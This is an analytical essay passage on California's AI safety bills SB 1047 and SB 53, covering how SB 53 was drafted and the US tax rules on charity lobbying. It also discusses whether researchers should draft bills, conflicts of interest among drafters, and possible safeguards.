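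Anthropic also asked for the change to penalties, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which calls it the most significant amendment to the bill. Brookings describes the result as a ban on suing until critical harm is imminent or has happened. The final text was a little stronger, since it allowed penalties for any violation that injured someone or damaged property, and listed injunctions separately, without requiring harm first. Calvin noted that California courts already grant injunctions only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. The Attorney General might therefore have been able to stop a dangerous release in advance, but could not have fined a careless developer whose model had neither done damage nor created an imminent threat.

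SB 53 restored fines that can apply before any harm occurs, though for different violations. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its safety practices, failing to report an incident or breaking its own published plan. The fines are far smaller. For the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, 10% of the training cost would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

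The safety plan requirement also changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The bill at first exempted developers that could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, but the Assembly committee had that exemption removed. The August amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied in negligence cases. Critics had argued that nobody could guarantee a model's safety. Brookings notes that the bill had never required a guarantee, but thinks this misreading probably contributed to the change.

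Six months after introducing SB 1047, Wiener dropped the regulatory division from the bill. Developers would have sent their plans to the division. Partly because it was gone, Wiener required them to publish redacted copies and give the Attorney General access to the originals. SB 53 depends heavily on this publication requirement.

CalCompute changed least. The Assembly committee wanted it in the state's university system, and Wiener agreed. Both bills describe a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The provision is easy to keep because neither bill obliges the state to act on it until the legislature provides money.

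### How Wiener and the sponsors made SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

Wiener did not wait for the group's final report, which was published in June 2025. The Senate had already passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0 in May. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* dates his next amendments to 8 July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener as saying that he was expanding the bill "into a broader effort to boost transparency". Because the Senate voted before these amendments, its unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the rules on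 safety plans and incidents that became the core of the law.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as their co-sponsor. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill's provisions one by one to the experts' report. The report had called for openness about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It had also stressed the risks of models that companies use internally, and SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of those risks. SB 1047 had no separate requirement of that kind.

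The report did not endorse any bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill drew on the report, SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. It also lists the changes Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. In their letter on an earlier version of the bill, the sponsors had praised that power as following the report's advice to keep thresholds up to date.

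By September 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

### What the first draft contributed

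The texts give some support to the view that SB 1047 set the terms for the later law, SB 53. Whoever wrote SB 53 plainly worked from the earlier bill. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, and earlier versions of it called the safety plan a "safety and security protocol", the name used in SB 1047. Wiener changed the name to "frontier AI framework" only in September 2025, and the definition still began with "documented technical and organizational protocols", exactly as it had in SB 1047.

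That does not show how much the sponsors' drafting mattered, because much of what survived came from elsewhere. SB 294 already included the safety plan before Wiener approached the sponsors. Calvin himself said SB 1047 wrote into law the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. By 2025 the legislature could describe published safety frameworks as industry practice, so an office starting from the experts' report might well have written a similar rule. CalCompute is better evidence that the first bill mattered. In their letter, the sponsors tied the main safety provisions to the report, but for CalCompute they cited only a similar cluster in New York.

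The other reading is that SB 53 became law because Wiener had dropped SB 1047's strongest provisions. SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no duty on cloud companies to check their customers. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply to an even narrower group. This suggests that coverage was not the real obstacle. Astral Codex Ten never believed the veto message and suspected pressure from Newsom's donors in the technology industry, but offered no direct evidence.

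SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but other things had changed too. Newsom had also said that regulation must rest on evidence, and by 2025 a panel he had appointed had given him a report to cite. Anthropic, which Calvin described in August 2024 as neutral on SB 1047, openly supported SB 53. Nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if it had had the same report and allies behind it.

The two readings are compatible. SB 1047 supplied a structure and some wording for the later bill, and the people who could block that bill decided how strict it would be. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, a drafter gains influence when the decisionmaker must accept or reject the whole text. Newsom faced that choice in 2024, since a governor cannot rewrite a policy bill, and he vetoed SB 1047. But its useful parts were easy to separate from the parts he disliked, and the bill Wiener sent him a year later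 contained mostly the useful parts.

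## Where research ends and advocacy begins

The CAIS Action Fund, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, exists partly because of American tax law. The Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. In a podcast interview quoted by Pirate Wires, Nathan Calvin said the centre was getting many inquiries from policymakers, including Scott Wiener, and wanted a group that could do "more direct policy work", which he said charities could not do. According to the article's corrected account, Wiener contacted the centre, the centre set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the new group to co-sponsor his bill.

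Calvin slightly overstated the restriction. A charity may lobby, and even draft bills, as long as it keeps within a limit.

### What the tax rules allow

The federal tax agency, the IRS, denies 501(c)(3) status to any organisation that makes lobbying a substantial part of its activities. By default, the IRS decides what is substantial case by case, considering staff and volunteer time as well as money. Most charities can instead choose a spending limit based on a scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes. The rate then falls in steps to 5% on anything above $1.5 million, and the total may not exceed $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year can therefore spend $300,000 of it on lobbying. If its lobbying exceeds the limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies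 too much over four years.

A 501(c)(4) organisation has no such limit. The IRS lets it lobby as its only activity, provided the legislation is relevant to its programmes.

The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines lobbying for charities that choose the fixed limit. A charity lobbies directly when it contacts a legislator or legislative employee, refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. A proposal that the charity supports counts as specific legislation even if nobody has introduced it. Lobbying expenditures include the cost of researching and preparing lobbying material and a share of overheads, according to a summary by Political Law Briefing (2026).

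Publishing a paper that recommends a particular law usually falls outside this definition, because the rules exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such a paper can take a side if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and if the charity doesn't distribute it only to people on one side. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary evidence is not exempt. One official example is a study that endorses a pending Senate bill to ban a pesticide and names the undecided senators. The study is exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it urged readers to write to those senators.

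Sending a legislator bill text that the charity favours is direct lobbying, unless the text is part of an analysis that meets the same standard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) exempts technical advice only if a committee or other governmental body requests it in writing and in its own name. A phone call from a senator's staff or a letter from one senator is not enough. The congressional staffers who asked Akash Wasil for draft legislation in 2023 could not have made a charity's draft eligible for this exemption just by asking.

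A charity has much more freedom when it answers a committee's written request. The answer need not be balanced, and it can include opinions that the committee asked for or that bear directly on the request, though every committee member must have access to it. If a committee wants a charity's help with a bill, it can probably keep that help from counting toward the charity's lobbying limit by asking for it in a letter. The statute has no exemptions for charities that keep the default test, but the law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the IRS has accepted both nonpartisan research and technical advice that a committee invites.

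In another of the official examples, a group publishes safety standards for electrical wiring, which electricians use and some states have made law. The group counts the cost of persuading legislatures as lobbying, but not the cost of writing the standards, because they had a purpose apart from legislation. The cost of writing standards that AI developers used might be excluded for the same reason. The cost of writing a model bill would be harder to exclude, since the bill's main use is to become law.

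Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities. They cannot choose the fixed limit on lobbying spending, and they pay tax on money they earmark for lobbying. But they can give general support to a charity that lobbies, or pay for the part of a project that isn't lobbying. The tax rules therefore let foundations fund some groups that draft bills.

### Should researchers write bills?

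Green-Lowe thinks researchers should use this freedom much more. In 2025 he went through the websites and LinkedIn profiles of people working on AI governance in the United States and estimated that there were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In his view, research changes policy mainly by helping advocates, so extra research is worth little when there are so few advocates to use it.

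Green-Lowe also argues that good proposals go unused because nobody drafts the legal text, and he lists eleven. In 2020, for example, the research group GovAI proposed that AI companies commit to sharing most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity, but Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the clause companies would need to add to their charters. He also lists compulsory insurance for AI developers. One of CAIP's founders had strongly supported the idea, but CAIP never settled how much cover to require or what to exclude. This partly undercuts his argument, because somebody has to study the insurance industry before anyone can write a good clause.

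Green-Lowe tells researchers at charities that their tax status doesn't oblige them to hedge every opinion, and he quotes the rule on nonpartisan analysis. He is right about published papers. If anything he is too cautious, since he suggests that a researcher might avoid endorsing a bill before Congress, and the pesticide study endorses one. But he also asks researchers to spend 5% as much time getting a paper to somebody with power as they spent writing it. Giving that person a bill they favour will usually count as lobbying, and the hours they spent drafting it may count too. Many charities could do this within their lobbying limits, but they would have to keep records.

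Green-Lowe's count is rough, as he says himself. He sorted people by job title, made "snap judgments" about who worked on AI governance, and kept the list private, though he offered to show it to people he trusted. He left out CAIP's ten employees, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy, he still got nearly three to one. Errors of this size wouldn't reverse his conclusion that researchers outnumber advocates, but the ratio can't show whether the next person hired would do more good in research or in advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, repeats his figure without a new count.

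Several replies to that essay questioned whether advocates know what to ask for. One commenter doubted that today's best safety practices would be enough. Another worried that campaigning for particular tests might do harm if future systems keep learning after release and the tests stop working. The essay's author answered that measures such as incident reporting would help people learn when existing methods fail. That is a good argument for laws that produce information, but a weaker one for a detailed bill built around one kind of test.

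*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, argues that current regulatory proposals cannot work properly without more targeted research. A bill can order a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities, but somebody has to develop a reliable test. The paper suggests that turning researchers into drafters would leave some drafts impossible to carry out. This is consistent with Green-Lowe's complaint about abstract studies that recommend nothing in particular, because the research the paper calls for is closely tied to policy.

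### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who uses expertise to narrow a decisionmaker's choice to a preferred policy, from an honest broker, who expands or clarifies the range of options. He considers both roles legitimate and objects mainly to stealth advocacy, in which experts present their political preferences as though the science required them.

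Pielke and the tax rules draw the line in different places. A charity that sends Congress a bill under its own name is lobbying under the tax rules, but it is open about being an advocate. A scholarly paper concluding that only one bill is adequate may be exempt from the lobbying limit and still be close to what Pielke criticises.

Green-Lowe would reply to the honest broker that busy congressional staff rarely want a longer list of options. Someone does have to narrow the options before a bill can exist. The two men disagree about whether experts should do that before they meet the legislator or leave it to someone voters can remove.

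Researchers also worry that the public will trust them less if they engage in advocacy. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements, chosen at random, in a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only gave information, one made a general call for action, and two backed specific policies. The scientist kept his credibility when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but lost some when he called for more nuclear plants. None of the statements changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group.

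The result suggests that the particular policy matters more than the act of recommending one. But each statement had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed small effects. A single post also cannot show what years of campaigning would do.

Taking sides in party politics looks riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some of about 4,000 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, while Biden supporters hardly trusted it more. Endorsing a candidate is a much stronger political act than drafting a bill, but a bill with supporters from only one party might provoke a milder version of the same reaction. Neither experiment tested legislators and their staff, who matter most to a drafter because they decide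 whether to rely on the text.

### Who stands to gain

A drafter may also have a financial interest in the text. In July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from the market SB 1047's audit requirement would create. Hendrycks replied that auditors would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was good enough. He also said Gray Swan had no plans to offer these audits.

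His reply dealt with auditing, but Pirate Wires had also suggested that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce the evidence auditors would examine. The article offered no evidence that this possible benefit had influenced the bill. Hendrycks then announced on X that he was giving up his equity in Gray Swan and would advise the company without pay. That removed the most obvious financial interest, but the bill had already passed the Senate.

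Supporters of the bill similarly complained that Fei-Fei Li's August 2024 Fortune article attacking it did not mention World Labs, her own AI company, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents. Li's interest arguably mattered more after the veto, when she helped lead Newsom's working group. In both cases readers deserved to know about the interest, but they could not have judged from it whether the argument was right.

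Such disputes also arise over work that does not legally count as lobbying. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Critics saw a donor's priorities entering government policy through a respected research institution, while RAND's defenders could point out that federal agencies had asked for its analysis. The tax limits on lobbying did not apply because the IRS does not count executive action as legislation, so a charity can send an agency a complete set of draft rules without using any of its lobbying allowance.

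Green-Lowe, who wants more advocacy, thought that working through the Biden administration had been a mistake. He believed that going around Congress made later laws harder to pass. Work on the administration's executive order was exempt from lobbying limits, but the order was still politically divisive because only one party supported it.

By 2026 the argument had moved on to who informs Congress about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes staff who turn to outside groups because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Companies offer briefings, and programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technical experts in government. A fellow in a member's office may have more influence over a bill's text than an outside group that emails a draft, and the public is less likely to notice the fellow's influence.

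Some critics say these programmes have too many links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks they do more good than harm, especially if fellows stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on private money to pay for experts it could hire itself.

### Possible safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
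|---|---|---|
| Separate charity and lobbying group | Keeps the charity within its tax limit | The same people and donors may stand behind both |
| Disclosure of drafting and funding | Lets legislators allow for an interest | The interest remains, and so does the narrow choice |
| Several options instead of one bill | Leaves more of the decision to the legislator | The drafter still picks the options |

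The Center for AI Safety shows the limits of putting research and lobbying in separate organizations. Its Action Fund could lobby freely, but Hendrycks ran the Center, a charity, and also testified for the bill, so critics had no reason to treat the two groups as independent. Separation works better when the people who run the research and decide its conclusions are not the people who advocate for the bill.

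Existing disclosure rules reveal little about drafting. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that these organisations must report their political activities publicly, but that the identities of their large donors generally stay private. A legislator could not tell from this who wrote a particular clause. A drafter could put its name, its funders and any financial interests at the top of the text. This would give opponents an easier target, so some groups would probably prefer to stay anonymous.

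Offering several drafts comes closest to the role of Pielke's honest broker. If a charity really favoured none of them, it might also have a good case that it was not lobbying, since it would not be expressing a view on any specific proposal. However, a group could pair its favourite bill with two bad ones, and good alternatives take time to write. It is more practical to write one draft that leaves two or three choices open, such as who enforces the law or which companies it covers, and to explain briefly the drawbacks of each option.

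Congress once had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. From 1972 until the 1990s, it wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. Transformer puts its final budget at $22 million a year, and one advocate of reviving it thinks an equivalent would now cost about $100 million. Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025. Outsiders could still send in bills, but a new office would give legislative assistants someone to ask about them who had no stake in the answer.
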